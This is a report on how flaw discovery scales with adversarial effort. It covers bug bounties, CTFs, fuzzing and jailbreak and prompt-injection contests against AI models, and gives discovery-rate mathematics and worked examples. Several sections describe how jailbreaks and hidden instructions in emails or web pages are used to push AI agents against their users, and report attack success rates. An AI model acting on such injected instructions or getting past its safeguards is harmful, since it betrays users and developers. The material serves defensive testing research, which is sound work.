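# How returns on human adversarial effort scale with team size, time and collaboration

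## What counts as effort, a flaw and a return

Adversarial effort is work that people spend trying to make a system fail. Security researchers look for weaknesses in software, Go and chess players look for positions that a program misplays, and testers look for wordings that get a language model to do something its developer has forbidden. In each case somebody has to decide how much searching to pay for. That decision depends on the returns, meaning how many more weaknesses another hundred hours or another hundred people would find, and how much sooner. The figures on returns come from several communities that use similar names for different things, so they are hard to interpret until the terms are defined.

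In this report, a flaw is a distinct weakness that an attacker can exploit, and a searcher is one person looking for flaws. An attempt is one try at an attack, and a break is an attempt that succeeds. A single flaw can produce any number of breaks, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from counting breaks as flaws.

### Where the evidence comes from

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with authorization, to find its flaws before an enemy does. For AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods". People also use the term more loosely, and CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, objects that they apply it to every kind of AI testing when red-teaming is only one phase of testing. A red team's report lists what the team found but often leaves out how long the team worked and which approaches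 failed.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. The organization running it keeps the reports, their dates, the finders' names and the sums paid, but it does not see the search itself. According to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022), 30 to 40 percent of submissions duplicate flaws that somebody else had already found, and a searcher can spend weeks on a bug for which only the first reporter gets paid. Payment records do not show that time. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 35 programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organizations, and left search costs out of its model because the data offered no reliable proxy for them. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*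 (2023) reports a similar gap in the research as a whole, which mostly draws on the programs' side.

In a jailbreak competition, organizers invite the public to attack AI models for prizes over days or weeks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it is meant to refuse. Some contests instead test prompt injection, where instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, are meant to make it act against its user. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection.) These events are now regular, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of one of them between late 2025 and August 2026. The platform can log both successful attempts and failed ones, which people don't submit to bounty programs. The log doesn't include thinking done away from the keyboard or practice on other models.

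A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) gives teams timed hacking problems with planted flaws. The scoreboard records the minute each team solved each problem, and the organizers know how many flaws they planted. The scoreboard does not show how many members of a team worked on a problem. Planted flaws are also designed to be found, unlike flaws in real systems.

Preparation against a game engine is the oldest of these activities and the worst documented. Players, alone or in teams, study a program, often by playing many practice games against a copy, until they find a type of position it handles badly. They then steer a real game toward that type of position. Game records show the moves and the result, but the hours of study are usually known only from the players' recollections, if at all.

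### Four measures of effort

Reliability engineers plot accidental failures against time. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed plotting security breaches against the attacker's effort instead, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They would measure security as the effort needed to reach the next breach. They acknowledged that effort is an awkward quantity because it indirectly measures money, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability all at once. A bribe, one of their examples, costs a lot of money but takes no time. The doctoral thesis *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996) adds education, computer time and time online to the list.

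In practice researchers pick one of four stand-ins: person-hours, attempts, searchers or money.

Person-hours come closest to what an employer pays for, but they are often estimates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 hours of effort in the bounty that Anthropic ran on a prototype safeguard for its model Claude. That figure was estimated from usage logs and calibrated against the hours participants said they had worked. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the top of the range is more than twice the bottom. Some hours are also more productive than others. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from monitored break-in experiments to propose that an attacker passes through three phases. Attackers rarely succeed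 while learning the system, succeed much more often while working through standard attacks, and rarely succeed again once those run out and they have to invent new ones. If this is right, ten hours from one person are not equivalent to one hour from each of ten people.

Counting attempts is an imprecise way to measure effort because the size of an attempt varies. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people in 45-minute sessions made 82 attempts, about 5.5 per person-hour, and each attempt averaged 6.7 turns of conversation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts. At the first study's rate, those attempts would have taken some 327,000 person-hours, or a full-time month for every participant, which is hard to believe. More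 likely, a contestant who has a promising text can submit variations on it in seconds, which would make an attempt in the contest a far smaller unit of work.

The number of searchers depends on who qualifies as one. Sharma and colleagues report inviting 405 people to the Claude bounty, while Anthropic counts 183 who were active. Using the mean estimate of total hours, that is about 12 hours per invited searcher or 26 per active one. A head count also gives the best searcher the same weight as a casual participant.

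Money can mean the prize on offer, the sum paid out, or what the search cost the people who did it. A week-long public challenge on Claude drew more than 300,000 chats from 339 participants and paid $55,000 to four teams, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. That comes to roughly 18 cents a chat, but most participants earned nothing, so the payout is a poor measure of what their labor would have cost at a wage. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) distinguish the cost of producing a finding from its market price, which also reflects scarcity, exclusivity and legal risk. They add that the cost of a finding depends on the stage at which it is counted. Their formula divides the total cost of generating and checking reports by the number that prove genuine. If 1,000 candidate reports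 cost $10,000 to generate and $90,000 to check, and 5 percent are real, a candidate costs $10 to generate and a confirmed flaw costs $2,000.

So there is no fixed rate for converting between the four. One can convert between them within a single event, using that event's own records, but the same conversion should not be applied to other events.

### Three measures of return

Time to first success is the effort spent before the first break. It is the natural measure of how long a safeguard will hold, and testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, use it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, a member of that team, one model took about ten minutes to break and another, released six months later, took over seven hours. The measure is, as Davies says, "pretty rough". The ten-minute attack was already public, so the figure excludes any work that went into inventing it.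 The time also depends on what counts as success. Getting one forbidden answer is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. If testers find no break, the hours they spent are only a lower bound on the hours required.

The number of distinct flaws matters most to a defender who means to repair them. The discovery curve plots this number against cumulative effort, and its slope is close to what *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the discovery rate, the number of unique validated vulnerabilities per unit of time. It is hard to decide which flaws are unique, though for software there is at least a procedure. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) describes how Google's engineers mark bugs as duplicates when they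 trace them to the same underlying problem. Most reports to Google's program lead to no product bug.

A flaw in a language model can't be traced to a faulty line of code. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and task, which left 8,648 breaks. They then used language models to label the strategy behind every submission, grouped the labels into nearly 1,000 clusters, and reduced those to 27 strategies. The contest therefore produced thousands of findings or a couple of dozen, depending on how finely attacks are grouped. A strategy does not correspond exactly to a flaw either, since one strategy may work for different reasons on different models. Dziemian and colleagues say they do not know the right way to handle a participant who submits the same strategy repeatedly.

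AI developers and contest organizers most readily publish breaks per attempt, usually called the attack success rate (ASR). This rate depends on what counts as an attempt and what counts as a break. Dziemian and colleagues separate chats, in which a participant tries something out, from submissions, which the participant sends for judging after seeing what the agent did. Their 8,648 breaks are 3.2 percent of 271,588 chats, which is the rate under their own definition, and 12.8 percent of 67,634 submissions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much more the rate can change when a study credits the attacker with the best of many tries. If a request gets through 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 percent. Both kinds of figure have appeared in the literature as the "attack success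 rate". The judge's errors can also distort comparisons between systems. In one of the paper's examples, two systems each fail exactly half the time, but a judge that is right in 80 percent of cases for both scores one at 46 percent and the other at 60 percent because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

A hypothetical example shows how much the three measures can differ. A team attacks a chatbot for four weeks, making 1,000 attempts a week, and first succeeds on attempt 30.

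| End of week | Attempts so far | Breaks so far | Distinct flaws so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 60 | 6 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 200 | 6 |

The team's success rate rose every week, from 2 percent in the first to 8 percent in the fourth, but the team found no new flaws after the second week and was reusing what it knew. Time to first success was fixed on the first day. A manager deciding whether to pay for a fifth week would say yes judging by breaks and probably no judging by flaws. Real contests raise the same problem because prizes often reward breaks. The 2025 agent contest, for example, paid partly by the total number of them. Littlewood and colleagues had already noted in 1993 that some vulnerabilities allow many more breaches with little effort after the first, and they restricted their effort-to-breach measure to the first breach through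 each vulnerability.

### Scaling exponents

Researchers often summarize such a curve with one number, the scaling exponent. If output grows as input to the power *a*, the exponent is *a*, and multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10 to the power *a*. Ten times the input gives 10 times the output at an exponent of 1.0, about 4 times at 0.6, and about 12.6 times at 1.1. Returns diminish when the exponent is below 1, as one would expect when searchers find the easy flaws first, and increase when it is above 1.

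If the exponent is 0.6, a search ten times as large takes about two and a half times as much effort per flaw on average, and finding twice as many flaws takes roughly 3.2 times the total effort. If the exponent is 1.1, the larger search takes about a fifth less effort per flaw.

An exponent can be interpreted only if its input and output are specified. In the four-week example, attempts quadruple between the first row and the last. For the same team in the same month, breaks rise tenfold, which gives an exponent of about 1.7, while flaws rise by half, which gives about 0.3. The choice of input matters just as much. From the same HackerOne data, Maillart and colleagues estimate an exponent of about 1.1 for bugs found against the number of searchers, and a weekly rate of discovery that falls as time since launch to the power −0.4, which implies a running total that grows as time to the power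 0.6. These results are compatible because the number of searchers and the time since launch are different inputs.

### Three questions

A search may find more flaws if the same people spend more hours on the same target, if more people, each with a fresh eye, split the same total hours, or if the same people work the same hours but share what they find. Littlewood and colleagues expected the way different attackers' breaches add up to depend on whether the attackers communicate and learn from one another. Evidence that isolates the effect of hours, people or sharing is scarce. A bounty that attracts twice as many searchers normally gets more total hours from them too, so an exponent fitted to the number of searchers mixes the effect of people with the effect of time.

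## The mathematics of searching for flaws

### A discovery rate for each flaw

Suppose a searcher finds flaw *i* at a constant rate λᵢ per hour. At a rate of 0.1 the average wait is 10 hours, and at 0.001 it is 1,000. The chance that the searcher has still missed the flaw after *t* hours is e^(−λᵢt), so the expected number of distinct flaws found by then is the sum of 1 − e^(−λᵢt) over all the flaws. *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) traces this model of debugging to work from the mid-1980s. The model assumes that all hours are interchangeable, all rates are fixed, and each flaw is unrelated to the rest. People break all of these assumptions, but the model is still useful as a baseline.

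Suppose a target has 10 easy flaws at a rate of 0.1 per hour, 100 medium ones at 0.001 and 1,000 hard ones at 0.00001.

| Hours of search | Easy flaws found | Medium | Hard | Total | Hours to the next find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 20.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 63.2 | 10.0 | 83.2 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 205.2 | 110 |

The searcher has found about 20 flaws after 100 hours, 83 after 1,000 and 205 after 10,000. Those 10,000 hours are about five years of full-time work for one person, and more than 900 flaws remain unfound.

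If nobody repairs the flaws, each one keeps producing breaks at its own constant rate. Total breaks therefore grow by a steady 1.11 an hour, unlike the number of distinct flaws found. After 1,000 hours the log contains about 1,110 breaks but only 83 distinct flaws, and nine-tenths of the breaks come through the ten easy flaws.

### Where power laws come from

The discovery rate for flaws of equal difficulty decays exponentially. The ten easy flaws yield one find an hour at the start, but only one every 22,000 hours after 100 hours of searching. The rate for the whole mixture falls much more slowly, from 1.11 new flaws an hour to 0.10 after 100 hours, 0.05 after 1,000 and 0.01 after 10,000, because when one class runs out, a larger and harder class still yields finds.

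Between 100 and 10,000 hours, the total grows tenfold for a hundredfold increase in effort, which is a scaling exponent of 0.5. This exponent comes from the mixture, in which each step up in difficulty divides the rate by 100 and multiplies the number of flaws by 10, or 100 to the power 0.5. Within that range, though, the exponent falls from 0.61 between 100 and 1,000 hours to 0.39 between 1,000 and 10,000, so two studies of the same target at different stages could report quite different exponents.

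After *t* hours a searcher has found nearly all the flaws with rates well above 1/*t* and almost none with rates well below it, so new finds come mostly from flaws with rates near 1/*t*. Suppose the density of flaws at rate λ is proportional to λ^(−1−*a*), with *a* between 0 and 1. Multiplying that density by λe^(−λt) and integrating over all rates gives the pace of new finds, which is proportional to *t*^(*a*−1). The running total then grows as *t*^*a*. If *a* is 0, each tenfold band of rates holds the same number of flaws. The pace is then *k*/*t* for some constant *k*, and the total grows with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort yields the same number of new flaws.

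Repeated jailbreak attempts follow the same arithmetic. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed data from 2024 in which researchers repeatedly attacked AI models with each of 159 forbidden requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over all the requests, it fell more slowly, as a power law, because a few requests had such low success rates that they took a very large number of attempts to succeed.

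For example, if success rates per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that *n* attempts all fail is 1/(*n* + 1). After 99 attempts, one request in a hundred is still unbroken, although a request with a success rate of one half would almost certainly be broken within ten. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent −*b* appears only if the density of success rates near zero behaves like *p*^(*b*−1). One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, was broken on every request within the sampling budget. It had no group of very hard requests, and its curve fell faster than any power law. The theorem doesn't depend on the models tested, which are now old.

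### The limits of software reliability

Engineers met this problem long before language models existed. The chance that a single bug survives testing falls exponentially with testing time *t*, but when Adams (1984) reviewed the bug records of IBM's mainframe operating systems, he found that the failure rate of whole systems fell only as *k*/*t*. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) set out to explain this difference in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*.

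In one model of software testing, testers run *t* random tests and fix every bug that causes a failure. *N* is the number of bugs left and *E* is the chance that the next test fails, so *N* falls at the rate *E*. The argument borrows from thermodynamics, but its core is one line of calculus. The quantity *N* + *Et* changes at the rate *t* × d*E*/d*t*, which is negative because the failure rate is falling. It starts at *N*₀, the original number of bugs, so *Et* can never exceed *N*₀. If a program began with 1,000 bugs and has gone through a million random tests, the chance that it fails the next one is at most one in a thousand.

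Brady and colleagues also argue that in a large system, *E* stays close to *k*/*t* over the whole practical range, from about as many tests as there were bugs up to the number of possible inputs. The number of bugs left then falls only with the logarithm of the amount of testing. This would explain a rule of thumb among reliability engineers that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run 10,000 hours between failures. They say that 10,000 hours between failures is the best one can expect from that much testing, and that the result will usually be worse. A related result, which they call Murphy's law, is that testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with the tests the program has passed.

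Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, restate a similar ceiling that they had proved in 1996. A flaw with rate λ contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate after *t* hours. This contribution is largest when λ = 1/*t*, where it equals 1/(e*t*), or about 0.37/*t*. So *N* flaws together contribute at most *N*/(e*t*), whatever their individual rates. For the 1,110 flaws in the example, the ceiling after 10,000 hours is 0.041 failures an hour, and the true figure is 0.009.

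The ceiling holds for any mixture of fixed rates. The claim that real systems stay near *k*/*t* is weaker because it requires rates spread over many orders of magnitude. If the flaws are few or similar, the failure rate falls exponentially and ends up far below the ceiling, as Brady and colleagues concede for small systems. They interpret the IBM data as showing that the density of bugs scales as λ^(−1.5) at high rates and as λ^(−1) at low ones. The first matches the mixture in the worked example, with an exponent of 0.5, and the second gives the logarithmic curve.

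Bishop and Bloomfield doubt that the distribution is a power law. A fault causes a failure only if the program takes a particular series of branches to reach it, so the fault's rate is a product of many probabilities. Such products tend toward a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. They cite an analysis by Mullen in which a log-normal curve fitted the IBM data better than Adams's power law. For the IBM and Stratus operating systems Mullen studied, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate was between about 2.6 and 3.5. At a value of 3, the rates of the middle two-thirds of faults span a factor of about 400. Bishop and Bloomfield's own check used a single program of some 10,000 lines with 28 known faults, too few to learn much from about the rarest ones.

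Over a limited range of effort, a power law and a log-normal distribution are hard to tell apart. They differ in the extreme tail, where the log-normal has fewer very hard flaws. Someone who extrapolates a power law far beyond the data may therefore overestimate what a longer search will find.

### Models with equal flaws

The best-known alternative is the Goel–Okumoto model of 1979. It gives the expected number of flaws found by time *t* as *M*(1 − e^(−bt)), where *M* is the total number of flaws and *b* is the discovery rate they all share. Lyu notes that the formula is exact only if every flaw has the same rate.

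In the worked example, a Goel–Okumoto curve gives far too low an estimate of the total number of flaws. The searcher has found about 54 flaws after 500 hours and 83 after 1,000, and a curve through those two points puts the total at 116. A manager who trusted it would think the search nearly three-quarters done, when the searcher has found 7.5 percent of the flaws. Another 9,000 hours would turn up 122 more, over three times the number remaining according to the curve. Critics of the model have reported this tendency in real data, according to Lyu. The estimated total is sometimes close to the number already found and sometimes infinite.

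Lyu still defends the exponential curve as a first approximation to every model with a finite number of faults, and says it works well even when its assumptions fail. That seems fair for describing a test program over a modest period, or for flaws of similar difficulty. But it is a poor reason to trust the estimate of *M*, which depends on the part of the curve that nobody has seen yet. The problem is the assumption of equal rates, not the finite stock, which the worked example also has. The later Musa–Okumoto model sets no upper limit on finds and has them grow with the logarithm of time, which is much closer to the curve of Brady and colleagues.

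### Fuzzing and the cost of new flaws

Fuzzing is automated testing in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program enormous numbers of random or randomly altered inputs until something breaks. It fits the assumptions of the rate model more closely than any human search does. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 open-source programs. They found that finding the same vulnerabilities in half the time takes twice as many machines, but finding linearly more vulnerabilities in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

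In one benchmark of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, the fuzzer took 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of them on one machine, and would take less than a minute on 512. Adding machines helps much less with finding new vulnerabilities. In a hypothetical example from Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month and finds five new critical ones. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker would need about 250 million machines to find another five.

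Nobody ran 512 machines, however. Böhme and Falk recorded ordinary campaigns and divided the time stamps by the number of machines they wished to simulate, on the assumption that machines share everything instantly at no cost. The proportional speed-up therefore follows from the method. What the data do test is how finds accumulate as a fuzzer runs longer, and there a logarithmic curve fitted well, explaining over 97 percent of the variation in vulnerabilities found on that benchmark. On three of six programs in another set, progress was slower still. (There they counted inputs that reached new behavior in the program, the usual measure of progress for the fuzzer they were using, and not vulnerabilities.)

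They explain this with the rate model, counting attempts instead of hours. Their simulations produced the logarithmic curve when each doubling of difficulty had the same expected number of bugs, which is the 1/λ density that Brady and colleagues had derived. They point out that the curve would not appear if all bugs were equally likely to be found or if only one existed. The chance of finding one particular bug rises almost in proportion to the number of machines until it reaches about 63 percent, so extra machines help an attacker who needs one specific flaw much more than a defender who wants to find all of them.

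The same asymmetry holds in the worked example. Ten searchers who share everything and have nothing to learn could find the first 83 flaws in 100 hours each, while one searcher would need 1,000 hours. Those flaws take an average of 12 person-hours each however many people search, and the next 122 take an average of 74.

### What carries over to people

People also pick the easy flaws first, so their discovery curves should bend for the same reason. The exponents may differ, though, because a person remembers what failed, while a fuzzer may try the same thing twice. People also leave when new flaws become rare, so the curve flattens faster when plotted against calendar time than against hours worked. And they don't share everything instantly. When Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers in parallel without sharing useful inputs between them, the group did little better than 32 cruder fuzzers that learned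 nothing from their own results.

The biggest difference is that people change their methods. Practitioners commenting on the fuzzing results raised this objection, and one noted that a better technique can reduce the effort needed to reach a bug by orders of magnitude. The rate at which a flaw is found therefore depends on who is looking and how. Even in fuzzing, coverage of one program, LibXML2, unexpectedly began to grow faster after a long slow phase.

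AI searchers provide a recent example. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven language models searched the same 12 targets for bugs. Over three successive equal budgets, the model Grok found 18, then 6, then 1 new bug. In the last of those intervals, another model, Opus, found 14 bugs that it had not found before, so Grok's decline did not mean that few bugs were left. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models' record in vulnerability research, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, and people reported severe bugs that had survived for a decade or more several times as often as before. Some of that increase may simply reflect more searching, but it is also what one would expect if the new searchers are much quicker at finding flaws that people find very slowly.

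### Searching in parallel

Suppose that several people attack the same target and stop at the first success. Suppose also that one person's time to success is exponentially distributed with an average of *T* hours, so that someone who has failed for 50 hours is no nearer to success than at the start. The chance that one person has not succeeded after *t* hours is e^(−t/T). If *N* people search independently, the chance that none of them has succeeded is that number raised to the power *N*, or e^(−Nt/T). The team's time to success is therefore also exponential, with an average of *T*/*N* hours. On average, the team finishes *N* times sooner, and the total work is still *T* person-hours.

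Computer scientists rely on this result when they run copies of a randomized algorithm in parallel and use the answer from whichever finishes first. *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (2012) describes exponentially distributed waiting times as the ideal case, because no other distribution gives a better speed-up.

People have to learn a target before they can attack it. If that takes each of them *L* hours, the expected wait becomes *L* + *T*/*N*, and the total bill, with everyone working until the first success, becomes *NL* + *T*. With *L* = 20 and *T* = 200:

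| Searchers | Expected wait (hours) | Total person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 220 |
| 2 | 120 | 240 |
| 5 | 60 | 300 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 20 | 30 | 600 |
| 100 | 22 | 2,200 |

One person takes 220 hours. Ten people finish in 40 but use 400 person-hours. Adding a second person saves 100 hours and takes 20 more person-hours, while going from 10 people to 20 saves only 10 hours and takes another 200 person-hours. No team can finish in under 20 hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 11. Research on programs that solve logic problems has run into the same limit. *Using Sequential Runtime Distributions for the Parallel Speedup Prediction* (2024) notes that the proof of a full *N*-fold speed-up covers only exponentially distributed run times with no fixed start-up period.

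If avoiding an hour of delay is worth *d* hours of work, the best team size is *N* = √(*dT*/*L*). With the figures above and *d* = 10, that gives ten people. A soft target doesn't justify a team. In the 1,110-flaw example, the first break takes less than an hour of searching, so adding nine people, who would each need 20 hours of learning, would bring it forward by less than an hour.

Learning time also reduces the number of distinct flaws found in a fixed number of person-hours. Out of 1,000 person-hours, one searcher spends 980 attacking the example target and finds 82 flaws. Ten identical searchers have 800 hours left after learning and find 73, and 25 have 500 left and find 54. If searchers are interchangeable, a larger team with the same total hours finishes sooner but finds fewer flaws.

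### Shared blind spots and diverse searchers

Searchers with the same training tend to try the same things. Suppose that all ten members of the team, after their 20 hours of learning, spend 40 hours on the same standard attacks, and that all of these fail. Having ten people then speeds up only the remaining 160 of the original 200 hours. The expected wait is 20 + 40 + 16 = 76 hours, nearly twice the figure for independent searchers. Even an unlimited team could not get below 60 hours, because time spent on the same failed attacks, like learning time, does not shrink as the team grows. If the members divided the standard attacks among themselves, or started with different habits, the team would avoid most of the 40-hour delay.

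A permanent blind spot is worse, because extra hours don't help a team that has one unless somebody in it learns a new way of looking. If only one searcher in five is able to notice a flaw, ten people with identical backgrounds either all can see it or all cannot, so the team has a 20 percent chance of ever finding it. If their backgrounds are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them can see it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent.

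Brady and colleagues treat this kind of testing as focused testing. A team that runs *t* tests on one tenth of a uniform program makes that tenth as clean as 10*t* random tests on the whole program would, but leaves the other nine tenths unchanged. The failure rate the team measures is therefore almost no evidence about the part it didn't test. In Brady and colleagues' experience of software development, a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, and then the next tester quickly finds important bugs. Maillart and colleagues use this to explain why bug bounties work, since each researcher has slightly different skills and habits of mind and so tests the software in a slightly different environment.

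Brady and colleagues also advise having different testers work in parallel, not one after another, because each tester will then find bugs more often. In the rate model, the same people working the same hours find the same expected number of distinct flaws either way, so working in parallel only reduces the calendar time.

The worked example illustrates how much diversity among searchers could add. One searcher has spent 100 hours on the target and found about 20 flaws, and the budget allows 100 more hours. If the same person continues, the expected gain is about 10 flaws. A newcomer who needs 20 hours to learn the target, and who finds the same flaws easy and the same flaws hard, would add about 8. But if the flaws the newcomer finds easy are unrelated to those the first searcher finds easy, the expected gain is about 18. Real searchers presumably fall between these two cases, and the exponents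 measured in bug bounties give some indication of where.

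## Adding searchers: evidence from bug bounties

Maillart and colleagues tried to measure how much an additional searcher adds to a bug bounty. They collected dated records of the rewards researchers earned in 35 public programs on HackerOne between December 2013, when the platform started, and February 2016. They then compared the programs.

The number of bounties grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, with an uncertainty of 0.03. Having ten times as many researchers was therefore associated with about 12.6 times as many bounties (range 11.7 to 13.5), or about 26 percent more per researcher. Taken literally, this implies increasing returns, with each additional researcher making the average researcher more productive.

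### What one researcher can expect

Individual researchers faced the opposite situation. The chance that a researcher makes a *k*-th find in a program falls as *k*^−1.85, while the total reward for *k* finds grows as *k*^1.40, since later finds tend to pay more. Maillart and colleagues multiply the two to get an expected payoff, which falls as *k*^−0.45. When they pool a researcher's finds from all programs, the exponents are −1.05 and 1.24, and the expected payoff rises as *k*^0.19.

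| Ten finds compared with one | Within one program | Across all programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting that far | 1/71 | 1/11 |
| Total reward | 25 times | 17 times |
| Expected payoff | 0.35 times | 1.5 times |

Maillart and colleagues conclude that it pays searchers to find a few bugs in one program and then move on to the next. To keep the expected payoff constant, a program would have to make total rewards grow as *k*^1.85, where *k* is the number of finds, so that ten finds paid 71 times as much as one. Programs' total payouts already grow as the number of bugs to the power 1.27, so ten times the bugs cost about 19 times the money. Maillart and colleagues doubt that programs can sustain this.

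The −1.85 describes how many researchers reach each number of finds. Because researchers differ, it doesn't show how any one person's chance of another find changes. On that curve, about 28 percent of those with one find in a program go on to a second, but 82 percent of those with nine go on to a tenth. The paper's model gives everyone the same fixed chance of continuing after each find, which would produce an exponential curve. A mixture of strong and weak researchers would produce a power law, just as a mixture of easy and hard flaws does. Some people also stop by choice, and reward records don't distinguish them from people who kept looking and found nothing more.

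### Launches and departures

The typical program's weekly bounties fell with time since launch, *t*, roughly as *t*^−0.4. At that rate, a program finds 40 percent as much in its tenth week as in its first, and 20 percent as much after a year. Running a program ten times as long yields about four times the total finds. Among the exceptions, Twitter's rate stayed almost constant, and the social network VKontakte's rate peaked months after launch.

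Part of the decline comes from people leaving. In the two simplest regressions, each program launched in a given month was associated with 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports that month to each existing program. The youngest programs lost the most, although Maillart and colleagues had expected the oldest to. In the regression that gives each program its own baseline, the loss shrinks as programs age and disappears at about 16 months. The −0.4 therefore reflects both the growing difficulty of finding bugs and the departure of people looking for them.

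The paper also gives conflicting values for two numbers. The decay exponent is −0.40 in the text and a caption, but −0.34 in the label on the plotted line. With the second value, ten times the duration would give 4.6 times the finds, so this discrepancy matters little. The more important conflict is over the upper limit on one researcher's bounties in a program, which is about 40 in the text and about 400 in the caption. Maillart and colleagues use this limit to argue that no single person can find most of a program's bugs. But 26 of the 35 programs had fewer than 90 finds in total, so a limit of 400 would not restrict anyone in them.

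### Are the returns really increasing?

The exponent of 1.10 comes from comparing different programs, so it may not predict what would happen if one program recruited more people. Suppose one company has ten times as much code as another, with the same density of bugs, and attracts ten times as many researchers, who each find as much as the smaller company's researchers do. The exponent is 1, although neither company has tried a larger crowd on the same code. If the bigger company's code is also worse, so that each of its researchers finds 26 percent more, the exponent is 1.10. Adding researchers to either company's code could still bring steeply diminishing returns. In the 1,110-flaw example, going from 1,000 hours to 10,000 yields only two and a half times as many flaws.

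The paper's regressions suggest that programs differ this much. Organizations with more popular websites received more reports. Popularity, average bounty, program age and new launches together explained about 32 percent of the variation in monthly reports, and giving each program its own baseline raised this to 65 percent. The fit that produced the 1.10 controls for none of these. It also uses totals since launch, so older programs have had longer to accumulate both researchers and bounties. Causation may also run the other way, since news of easy finds can attract searchers.

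Nobody recorded how many hours the researchers worked. If each researcher in the larger crowd worked 26 percent longer, perhaps because finding a bug at a famous company looks good on a résumé, both crowds would have found the same number of bugs per hour and the increasing returns would disappear.

Reward records also leave out people who earned nothing. *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, by the security company Sophos, says that the company's 2025 program had about 420 participants and rewarded about 52 reports, so probably seven in eight participants or more went unpaid. If researchers are counted only once they have earned a bounty, each has at least one find, and people who join and earn nothing change neither the number of researchers nor the number of finds. An exponent measured this way can hardly fall far below 1, even if recruiting more people yields very little. Rewards undercount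 finds as well. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) found a visible cash payment for only 19 percent of a much larger set of public HackerOne reports.

The true exponent could be slightly above 1 even if searchers do not make one another more productive. In Maillart and colleagues' data, the share of researchers with more than *x* bounties in a program falls as *x*^−1.63. A few people find far more than the rest, and a small crowd usually contains none of them. If that law held from the first bounty upward, 100 researchers drawn at random and working independently would typically earn about 11 times as many bounties as 10 would, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.05.

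### What a causal test would need

A bounty platform could test how adding searchers affects the number of flaws found. It would take a few dozen comparable private programs, with matching scope, rewards and duration, and randomly invite 20 people to some and 200 to the others, all from the same pool. If it invited its best people first, the larger groups would be less skilled on average. Participants would log all their hours, including those in which they found nothing, and the platform would count distinct flaws.

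Crowds should be compared by the number of people invited, because the number who take part depends on the target and on the crowd itself. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) models people as searching only if their cost is below a threshold. In the model, each person's chance of being paid for a given bug falls as others become more willing to search. By that logic, inviting ten times as many people would lead to less than ten times as much searching.

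An easier check would use one program's complete records, so that the target stays the same. An analyst would repeatedly draw random groups of 10, 20 or 50 of the program's researchers and count the distinct flaws each group had reported. The records would need to include duplicate reports. If Ann and Ben both found a flaw but only Ann got paid, a count based on rewards would miss that flaw in every group that included Ben but not Ann. Even with duplicates, the method would overstate what each person adds, because owners repair some flaws before a second researcher can find them.

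### Later studies

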